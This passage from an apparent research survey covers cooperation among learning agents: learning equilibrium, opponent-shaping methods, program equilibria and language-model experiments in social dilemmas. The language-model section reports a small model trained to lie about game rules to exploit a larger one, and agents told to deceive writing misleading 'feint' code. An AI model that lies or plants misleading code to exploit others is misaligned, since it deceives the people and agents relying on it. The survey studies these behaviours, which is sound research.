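*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, proposes a standard for these choices. It distinguishes the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which each principal submits a learning algorithm and receives its agent's long-run average reward. Two algorithms are in learning equilibrium if neither principal could raise its average reward by submitting a different algorithm. The term comes from a 2003 paper by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz.

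Learning equilibrium is a stricter standard than reaching a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Two naive learners in chicken reach a Nash equilibrium in which one swerves and the other goes straight. They are not in learning equilibrium, because the principal whose agent swerves could have submitted an agent that always goes straight. The other naive learner would then have learned to swerve, and the first principal would have received 40 instead of 0.

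Clifton and Riché also want the equilibrium to be good, so they start from a welfare function that the principals have agreed on. Each agent learns a policy that maximises this function and checks whether the other agent is doing the same. They divide time into blocks. If one agent departs from the agreed algorithm at any point in a block, the other spends the next block learning and applying a policy that keeps the first agent's reward low, then returns to cooperation.

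With Hutter's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and blocks of equal length, an agent that defects throughout one block earns 40 per round, then at most 10 per round in the next block, when it is punished. It averages at most 25, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. The limited punishment makes the algorithm forgiving, but one block isn't always enough to deter defection. If defecting alone earned 50 and mutual defection 20, the same pattern would average 35, more than steady cooperation. Such games would need a longer punishment, and the assumptions listed for Clifton and Riché's theorem do not exclude them.

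Under the theorem, two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and reach an outcome where no small change in policies would increase the welfare function. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each agent can verify whether the other's actions follow the agreed algorithm, which is a strong form of learning transparency. The agents must also have a punishment that leaves a defector worse off than cooperation does. Finally, the long-run averages can't depend on where the game starts, so no mistake can have a permanent effect. Clifton and Riché call this last assumption unrealistic for real-world agents.

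L-TFT, or "learning tit-for-tat", is designed for agents that can't verify each other's algorithms. It checks whether a policy that the cooperative algorithm would have produced fits the other agent's recent actions clearly worse than the best-fitting policy does. If so, L-TFT punishes the other agent. In ten runs per condition, L-TFT agents learned to cooperate with each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and to collect only their own coins in the Coin Game. When L-TFT played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. L-TFT also punished the naive learner in the Coin Game, but only by accepting very low payoffs itself.

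These tests paired L-TFT only with copies of itself and naive learners, not with opponents trained to exploit it, so they don't establish that L-TFT is in learning equilibrium. They also needed a good deal of tuning. In the Coin Game, several paths to a coin may be equally good, and an agent that took an unexpected one could look like a defector. Clifton and Riché had to keep the agents' choices fairly random to prevent this, which suggests that cooperative agents from different designers might punish each other for harmless differences in behavior.

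A greater weakness is that a game can have several learning equilibria that the principals rank differently. In the asymmetric concert game, both friends go to Bach under a utilitarian rule, for payoffs of 4 and 1, and to Stravinsky under an egalitarian rule, for 2 each. Punishment can hold the first friend to an average of 1.33 and the second to 0.67, which is less than each would get under either rule. Principals who agree on one of these rules can therefore sustain it. But if one submits a utilitarian agent and the other an egalitarian one, each agent will treat the other's behaviour as a violation and punish it, and both friends will do worse than under either rule.

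Clifton and Riché treat the choice of welfare function as an ethical judgement for the principals, and recommend that they make it together before deployment. Agreeing early may be easier, because the principals can choose a rule before they know the environment and therefore whom the rule will favour. They would still have to trust each other's reports of their agents' rewards, since the theorem assumes these are known.

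## Does cooperation survive more players and longer games?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from two agents choosing between two actions. Deployed agents may have to deal with several others at once, and cooperating may take many steps, none of which is cooperative by itself. Both changes make it harder for an agent to reward cooperation and punish defection.

### Why retaliation is harder in a group

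In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay a cost to benefit the others. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, use a simple version as their many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points for every other player who cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. With three players, A, B and C, the payoffs include:

| Who cooperates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
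| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Only B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose C starts to free-ride and A retaliates by defecting. C's payoff falls from 5 to 3, but B's falls from 2 to 0, even though B cooperated. B now faces two defectors and may stop cooperating too. With two players, retaliation hurts only the player who defected.

A single agent also has less influence in a larger group. If A cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round, one defection in a group of n players lowers that probability by 1/(n − 1). This reduces the defector's expected payoff in the next round by 2/(n − 1), which is 2 in a pair, 1 in a group of three and 0.5 in a group of five. Since the defector gains 1 by defecting, A can deter defection by itself only in a pair.

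A could instead defect whenever anyone else has defected. But then B's defection changes A's response only if the other players all cooperated. In a group of five, if the three players besides A and B each cooperate half the time, this happens in one round out of eight, so B's expected loss from defecting is only 0.25.

Several agents together can deter a defector. If k of the others respond in proportion, as A did at first, the defector loses 2k/(n − 1) in the next round. This loss is more than the gain of 1 if over half of the other players reciprocate.

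### Shapers in groups of three to five

Souly and colleagues extended SHAPER, the shaping agent whose memory spans many episodes, to groups of three to five players. They tested it in four repeated games with 100 rounds per episode. The other players were naive learners that updated after every episode.

A single SHAPER agent raised the group's total payoff more than a LOLA agent did in most games. SHAPER exploited the naive learners in every three-player game, but its success varied in larger groups. The advantage of both shaping methods over groups of only naive learners shrank as the number of players grew. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not work well in very large groups.

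They then replaced more of the naive learners with SHAPER agents:

| Game | Cooperators needed for a good outcome | Effect of more shapers on the total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | every cooperator adds to the total | highest when about a third of the players were shapers |
| Snowdrift | one | higher |
| Tragedy of the commons | 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5 | no gain |
| Stag hunt | about half the group or more | no gain |

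In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can raise the total payoff by getting naive learners to cooperate, but it lowers the total by defecting. With five players, the total is 5 + 7c, where c is the number of cooperators. One defecting shaper that got all four naive learners to cooperate would raise the total from 5 to 33, while three defecting shapers and two cooperating learners would reach only 19. These are idealised cases, not measured results. Souly and colleagues likewise attribute the decline to shapers exploiting the remaining naive learners too much.

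Snowdrift is chicken with more players. The players who clear the snow split a fixed penalty, and everyone benefits. One player is enough to clear it, so the total payoff is the same whoever does the work. According to Souly and colleagues, additional shapers helped determine which naive learner would be exploited. That learner therefore lost out as the total payoff rose.

This result seems to conflict with the crashes between shapers in two-player chicken. The training method may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues evolved whole groups of shapers together and kept the parameters of the most successful groups, so groups whose members clashed would tend to disappear. Shapers from separate designers would not have gone through this selection.

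In the tragedy of the commons, a player pays 3 to contribute, and everyone receives 5 if enough players contribute. In a single round, contributing raises a player's expected payoff only if the chance that the contribution is decisive is above 3/5. If all the others contribute independently with the same probability, this chance is at most 1/2 with three players, 4/9 with four and 3/8 with five. A good outcome therefore requires just enough players to contribute reliably while the rest free-ride. Two shapers managed this in the three-player game, where one contributed and the other didn't, but they failed in larger groups.

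Adding a player doesn't always make the task harder. Both the four-player and the five-player game need three contributors. If everyone chooses at random, the group succeeds 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

The stag hunt in these experiments differs from the two-player version discussed earlier. Hunting reduces a player's payoff by 3, but everyone shares the catch, including those who stay at home. With three players, each gets 3 if all hunt, but a player who stays at home while the other two hunt gets 4. This creates a temptation to free-ride that a true stag hunt doesn't have. So the failure of additional shapers here doesn't contradict the finding that shaping helps pairs of agents reach the stag equilibrium.

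All these results come from five random seeds per setting. The shapers in each group had trained together, so the experiments are closer to self-play than to cross-play.

### Programs that read several other programs

Agents that can read each other's programs could, in principle, find out who defected first and punish only that player. But the two-player solution doesn't extend directly to larger groups. In a three-player game, εGroundedFairBot would cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate the other two players' programs, each of which would do the same. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out, each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.001, the tenth layer would contain about 1,000 simulations, and the process might never end. It is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2, but then the program would cooperate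 blindly at least half the time.

The program could instead run just one of the other two, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. The same paper gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can cooperate or defect. Player 1 can cooperate, or punish one of them by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. Some of the outcomes are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs (1, 2, 3) |
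|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| cooperates | defects | cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| punishes 2 | defects | cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| punishes 2 | defects | defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| punishes 3 | defects | defects | 0, 11, 5 |

If player 2 defects first, it ends up with less than 6 only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is responding to a defection by player 3. If player 1 guesses wrong, the player who defected first gets 11.

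In the paper's solution, the programs simulate an imagined repeated game. They all read the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is the number of imagined rounds that have already taken place. If it is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including its own, as they would have acted in each earlier round. To simulate an earlier round, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on. Every simulation therefore has fewer rounds behind it than the one that started it, so the process must end. The simulations also show which programs defected in which round.

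With this shared randomness, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with five players, full cooperation gives each player 8, while a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Suitable programs can therefore sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium.

If each program has its own random numbers instead, the result still holds in games where a player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's action. Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but their tragedy of the commons does not, because the value of one contribution depends on how many others contribute. In general, without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs comparing source code can, and exactly which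 outcomes they can sustain is an open question.

These theorems prove that suitable programs exist, but not that learning agents would find them. Hutter's experiments on agents that predict each other's decisions involve only pairs.

### When cooperation takes many steps

In a matrix game, an agent can cooperate or retaliate in a single move. In most real situations, doing either takes a sequence of actions, and other agents must recognise what the agent is doing. The standard test of this is the Coin Game, in which agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Taking another agent's coin earns one point but usually takes two from that agent.

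If both agents take every coin they can, each averages zero reward. An agent must learn to reach coins before it can learn which ones to leave. An agent whose coin is taken may need several moves to retaliate.

Khan and colleagues found a flaw in this test when they compared SHAPER with the Good Shepherd, a simpler shaping agent. The Good Shepherd has no memory of earlier moves, so it shouldn't be able to retaliate. Yet it earned 5.44 per episode against naive learners, while SHAPER earned 4.63.

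In the Coin Game, the current position often reveals past moves. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, they have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and a new one has appeared beneath them. An agent can therefore respond to a defection without remembering it, so success in the game doesn't show that an agent can keep track of another's conduct over time.

Khan and colleagues also noticed that a fully trained shaper can reach all the coins before a new learner gets to any, so the learner receives no reward and learns nothing. The shaper then scores well because it is faster, not because it has influenced what its opponent learns. They recommend checking that a new learner can learn against an ordinary trained agent.

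They also used a harder game, "IPD in the Matrix". Agents see only part of a grid and collect Cooperate and Defect coins. When one agent catches another in a beam, the two play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of Cooperate coins it holds. An agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates 25% of the time. The average rewards per episode against naive learners were:

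| Agent | Its reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

In this game, shaping helped both agents. SHAPER collected nearly all the coins early on, especially the Defect coins, so the learner found mostly Cooperate coins and learned that holding them earned reward. SHAPER thus influenced the learner by controlling what it could pick up, which is impossible in a matrix game.

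Shapers still did badly against one another. Against itself, SHAPER earned 16.48 and M-FOS earned 16.25. When the two methods played each other, SHAPER earned 7.32 and M-FOS earned 5.08. Both had trained only against naive learners, as in the DUOS tournament, where they also did badly against each other.

### LOQA: changing what the opponent expects to gain

LOLA and POLA differentiate through an opponent's learning step, which takes a lot of computation when the policies are large neural networks. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by instead assuming that the opponent is more likely to take actions with higher values, according to a fixed formula. An action's value is the total future reward an agent expects after taking it.

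Suppose B expects 10 from cooperating and 9 from defecting. Under this formula, B cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If A becomes more likely to retaliate and this lowers B's value for defecting to 8, the probability rises to about 88%. Without computing second derivatives, A can estimate from recorded games how its own behaviour affects B's values, and then adjust its policy so that B prefers actions that help A.

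In the three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step against each other, close to the 0.35 that two agents earn when they always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they lost only 0.05 per step. POLA agents lost 0.03 against the same opponent but took eight hours to train, compared with two for LOQA.

Aghajohari and colleagues also enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because retaliating takes more steps. An agent passed their strictest test if it did well with its own kind and lost little to an agent that always defects. All LOQA runs passed on grids up to six by six, and two of three passed at seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than three by three.

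The comparison favours LOQA somewhat. Aghajohari and colleagues set the strictest threshold with LOQA's higher scores in mind. They also kept POLA and M-FOS at their published settings while increasing LOQA's data per update. They did not test whether an agent without memory would pass, so the flaw in the Coin Game may affect these results too.

LOQA can shape only opponents that choose actions based on each action's value, and it works only when agents choose from a fixed list of actions. In the experiments, LOQA had access to the opponent's true action values, although Aghajohari and colleagues say it could use its own estimates instead.

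### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity as a learning rule

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. Many learning algorithms use an "advantage", which measures how much better an agent does after a particular move than it expected to do in that situation. They make moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage at time t with

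A*(t) = A_own(t) + βd × H(t) × A_opp(t),

where A_opp(t) is the opponent's advantage, β sets the strength of the shaping and d is the discount factor. H(t) is the agent's record so far, which is the sum of its own earlier advantages with older ones discounted more.

The first term rewards what is good for the agent now. The second depends on both the agent's record and the effect on the opponent:

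| | Move helps the opponent | Move harms the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has done better than expected** | more likely | less likely |
| **The agent has done worse than expected** | less likely | more likely |

For example, let βd be 0.3, and suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its opponent. If the agent's record is +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.3 × 2 × 3 = +0.8, so the agent learns to cooperate more. If its record is −2, the modified advantage is −2.8, so it learns to cooperate less. The rule thus applies tit-for-tat's principle of returning good for good and bad for bad to learning.

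Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain assumptions, and that LOQA's differs only by a scaling factor. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. The rule therefore doesn't disturb good equilibria, but the term also vanishes at mutual defection, so it can't move agents away once they have settled there.

With more than two players, the rule adds up the advantages of all the others and multiplies the sum by the agent's record. The record doesn't distinguish players who helped the agent from those who harmed it. If one player treats the agent badly, the rule therefore favours moves that harm the others as a group, the same problem A faced when retaliating against C.

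### From coins to negotiation and apple picking

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents performed much like LOQA agents: they cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always defect. (Lee and colleagues, however, failed to reproduce Advantage Alignment's published results and mostly failed with LOQA's.)

Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. For every item, each agent bids between 0 and 5. If the bids add up to more than 5, the agents share the item in proportion to their bids. Suppose that each agent bids either 5 for everything, or 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the rest. If both kinds of item are equally common, the average payoffs per item form a prisoner's dilemma:

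| | Opponent bids selectively | Opponent bids 5 for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent bids selectively** | 2.17 | 1.33 |
| **Agent bids 5 for everything** | 2.33 | 1.50 |

Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises an agent's own reward, learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and were not exploited by agents that always bid high, but their training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues used the version of each agent that had earned the most during training. The game also has an obvious fair outcome, in which each agent gets the items it values more, so it doesn't test how agents handle disagreements about fairness.

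Melting Pot, a collection of environments for testing groups of agents, provides a harder test. In its Commons Harvest game, seven agents pick apples from six bushes and earn 1 point per apple. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Each agent sees only an image of its surroundings. Five copies of the tested agent play alongside two exploiters that harvest greedily.

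Scores are scaled so that an agent moving at random gets 0 and a reference agent trained to exploit the situation gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and no other method averaged more than 0.94. In one recorded game, two of the bushes survived longer than they did with PPO agents. The copies therefore coped with some selfish neighbours as well as each other. But 1.63 is the score of the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so a designer should not expect a single run to match it.

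### Companies, investors and climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy that runs for 100 years. By default it has five companies and three investors. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Every company benefits from lower risk, but only the one that spends the money bears the direct cost.

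With its original settings, the simulation was not much of a dilemma. Even when investors cared almost exclusively about climate action, total wealth and climate spending hardly changed. Companies that followed the original "cooperative" policy of spending 0.5% of their capital ended with a total wealth of about 3,500, while self-interested PPO agents reached about 4,000.

For a simplified version, Duque and colleagues proved that the incentives depend on how much risk each dollar removes. If it removes very little, spending is a waste for everyone, and if it removes a lot, a company's own spending pays for itself. In between, spending can benefit the group but not the company that pays, which creates a dilemma. In the full simulation, they therefore cut the cost of any given reduction in risk to one seventieth of the original, and their results apply to this altered economy.

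In the climate game, Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth, even though they were not directly rewarded for reducing climate risk. They reduced the final risk as much as the PPO agents did while spending less. They spent when the risk was rising, shared the cost and kept capital fairly evenly distributed among companies. PPO agents spent erratically, and their capital became concentrated in fewer companies.

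Duque and colleagues also varied the number of companies and investors while keeping the initial capital constant. Agents trained to maximise everyone's combined reward found good policies with two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, probably because a shared reward makes it hard for each agent to tell what its own actions contributed. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept finding the same solution in groups of up to ten.

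Reciprocity explains only part of this success. While an agent's policy is improving, its forecasts of its own reward lag behind, so on average it does better than expected. Its record is therefore usually positive, so the rule makes it favour actions that help the others, somewhat like an agent trained on everyone's combined reward. This effect fades as the forecasts catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents from settling into mutual defection.

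All companies also shared one set of parameters, and all investors shared another. Sharing parameters made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt PPO, so the comparison uses the better arrangement for each. Because the companies were copies of one agent, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one company's designer preferred to let the others pay.

### Which findings extend beyond two-player matrix games?

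The results from larger and longer games support some of the earlier findings more than others. Among the studies discussed so far, the evidence is:

| Finding | Two-player matrix games | Longer games | More than two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapers can steer naive learners | yes | yes, sometimes to the benefit of both | yes, but less so as the group grows |
| Agents trained with the same shaping method can cooperate | yes, in the prisoner's dilemma | yes, in the Coin Game and negotiation | yes, among copies in Commons Harvest and InvestESG |
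| Agents that predict each other's decisions can learn to cooperate | yes, in the prisoner's dilemma | no experiments | theorems about designed programs, no learning experiments |
| Shapers may crash in chicken | yes | no experiments | not observed in snowdrift, where the shapers had trained together |
| Shaping helps agents reach the stag equilibrium | yes | no clear benefit in Overcooked | no experiments without a temptation to free-ride |
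| Agents with different fairness norms fail to coordinate | yes | yes, in the bargaining Coin Game | no learning experiments, but a proof that Welfare Diplomacy can contain such conflicts |

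## Do the results hold for language models?

Most of the agents described so far started from random policies and learned only by playing. A language model starts with billions of parameters and habits learned from human writing, some of it about game theory. It can send messages to its opponent, and it can adapt within a conversation while its parameters stay fixed, as Weis and colleagues' much smaller networks did. These differences might help agents cooperate, but they also give agents new ways to mislead each other.

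### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Recent models are not especially cooperative to begin with. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents in four one-shot social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Five of them defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, but in a three-player public goods game it contributed in only about a fifth of its decisions.

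Smaller models sometimes cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma before any further training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows that they stop cooperating after ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers trained open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model played against itself and learned to increase its own reward.

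The models played three games of ten rounds each. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and never named the game, because the models had probably read about it. In another game, the models divided hats, books and balls, and both knew what each item was worth to the other.

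The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds secrets and messages. Each agent draws a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values each at 1. They send one message each, then both ask for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The pair earns most if both are honest about their hands and the winner takes all ten coins. An agent that wins half the time then has these average payoffs per round:

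| | Opponent asks for coins only when it wins | Opponent always asks for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks for coins only when it wins** | 50 | 25 |
| **Agent always asks for all ten** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation to be greedy. Being greedy raises an agent's own payoff by only 2.5 and lowers its opponent's by 25. An agent therefore does better by cooperating if this raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by more than 10 percentage points. Under Hutter's payoffs, the threshold is 33 points.

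Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection payoff and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Exchanging messages didn't prevent this. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still each asked for all the coins.

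### Training a model to reciprocate

The same researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which favours moves that help the opponent when the agent has been doing well. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, eight times on each game. In half of the training games, the agent played an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. They judged each move by comparing several games that started from the same random draws, so that they would not mistake luck for good play.

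The agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Their average payoffs per round in the splitting games were as follows, with the first agent's payoff first:

| Pair | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against a cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
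| Advantage Alignment against a greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator against a greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents, whereas unconditional cooperators lost a lot. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited those cooperators, as shapers in smaller experiments did with opponents that never retaliated.

The averages include some failures, such as the two of eight Trust-and-Split runs that ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Each agent played only a partner from its own training run, so the scores for two Advantage Alignment agents come from self-play. It remains unknown whether agents from separate runs would cooperate.

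A simpler approach is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games, where an agent first has to work out what counts as defection.

The researchers also tested removing parts of the method, with three runs per test. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even when they played against earlier versions of themselves. Without those earlier versions as opponents, the agents became greedy when dividing hats, books and balls. When the term was set too high, agents could increase it by doing badly themselves, because the term is a product and two negative factors make it positive.

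The recipe has so far worked for only one model family. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split broke down after about 400 training steps, and the model produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the opponent's advantages, although the finished agent plays without them.

### A small model can exploit a larger one

A small model can learn to exploit a much larger one. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 OpenAI model with roughly 120 billion parameters. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model began to earn more at the larger model's expense.

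One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a recorded example, its written reasoning worked through the arithmetic but did not mention that the opponent might be lying. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, the same kind of training also led to exploitation after about 150 steps.

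When a new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent instead, it learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most. This is better evidence of robustness than a score against a simple greedy agent, since the new agent could search for weaknesses. But the comparison favours Advantage Alignment because it had trained on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano had not. Both language models also ran with low reasoning effort, and might have noticed the lie with more.

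### Shaping an opponent by its moves alone

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models by putting the shaper's memory into its prompt. It needs no access to an opponent's weights or advantages. Before each move, the prompt lists what both players did in the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes, such as how often both cooperated. The count helps the shaper track how the opponent is changing.

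The opponent is a naive learner that updates after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes and, like M-FOS, learns from its total reward across all five.

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters. Each answered with a single token that stood for an action, so they could neither talk nor reason in writing. After training, their average payoffs per round were:

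| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did better than a fixed extortion strategy could. Such a strategy leaves its opponent at least the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 here, but the shaper's opponent scored 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. These scores come from games played after training, when both players had stopped learning. An opponent that kept learning might eventually have stopped cooperating.

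In chicken, every pair of naive learners ended with one player swerving and the other going straight, and either player could take either role. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and consistently got the outcome it preferred. It averaged 2.95 even when its opponent started out swerving only about a quarter of the time. Shaping thus pushes language models to go straight too. However, the shapers played only naive learners, which give way, so these tests could not show whether two shapers would crash, as smaller ones did.

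In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners settled on hare. When one player was a shaper, the runs consistently settled on stag. This is the strongest stag hunt result for shaping so far, although it comes from one small model and only five runs with a shaper.

The researchers had to change the shaper's goal to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs and left the opponent's payoffs alone. All runs then reached mutual cooperation, and the opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating while its opponent defects.

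### Programs that models write for each other

Language models can also write their policies as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had them write Python programs that can read each other's source code, which makes program equilibrium possible.

A model can use an opponent's code only if it understands the code. To test this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code.

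This test covers only part of what a player needs to know. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation behave identically against an opponent that always cooperates. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model can tell whether a program would retaliate against defection, and the threat of retaliation is what makes cooperating with it worthwhile.

In the games, the agents ran on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025 with about a trillion parameters. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a new program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

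The deceptive agents most often wrote programs that tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program. They were also the only ones that often wrote feints, code designed to mislead its reader. GPT-4o did this classification, so it may contain errors. One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score. But deception brought little extra reward. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only moderately to the other two.

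Whether the models reached cooperative program equilibria depends on how strictly we define the term. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, in which the types with higher payoffs spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable against the other two types, but so was a population of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. A program equilibrium in the strict sense would have to resist every possible program, not just two other types.

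It is also doubtful that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and turned into variants of tit-for-tat, which responds to past moves and needs no access to code. The experiments did not include a one-shot game, which would have separated the effect of visible code from that of repeated play. They also did not cover chicken or the stag hunt.

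### Changing the rules instead of the models

All these approaches change how the agents learn or what they can see. Tewolde and colleagues instead left the models unchanged and added rules that make cooperation worthwhile. Their six agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All but GPT-4o date from 2025. Qwen3-30B has 30 billion parameters, and the developers of the other models have not published their sizes.

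The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. The seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both name $2.

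Two of the mechanisms rely on records of past play. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players get new partners every round and see what those partners did recently. An extended version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved.

A mediator is a trusted third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. The mediator works much like a program that cooperates only with programs like itself, but nobody has to read any code.

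A contract moves payoffs from one player to another. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which ones to use.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too. In practice the mechanisms differed widely. The table averages the scores over the four games, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation:

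| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six agents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Extended reputation | 0.23 | not tested |
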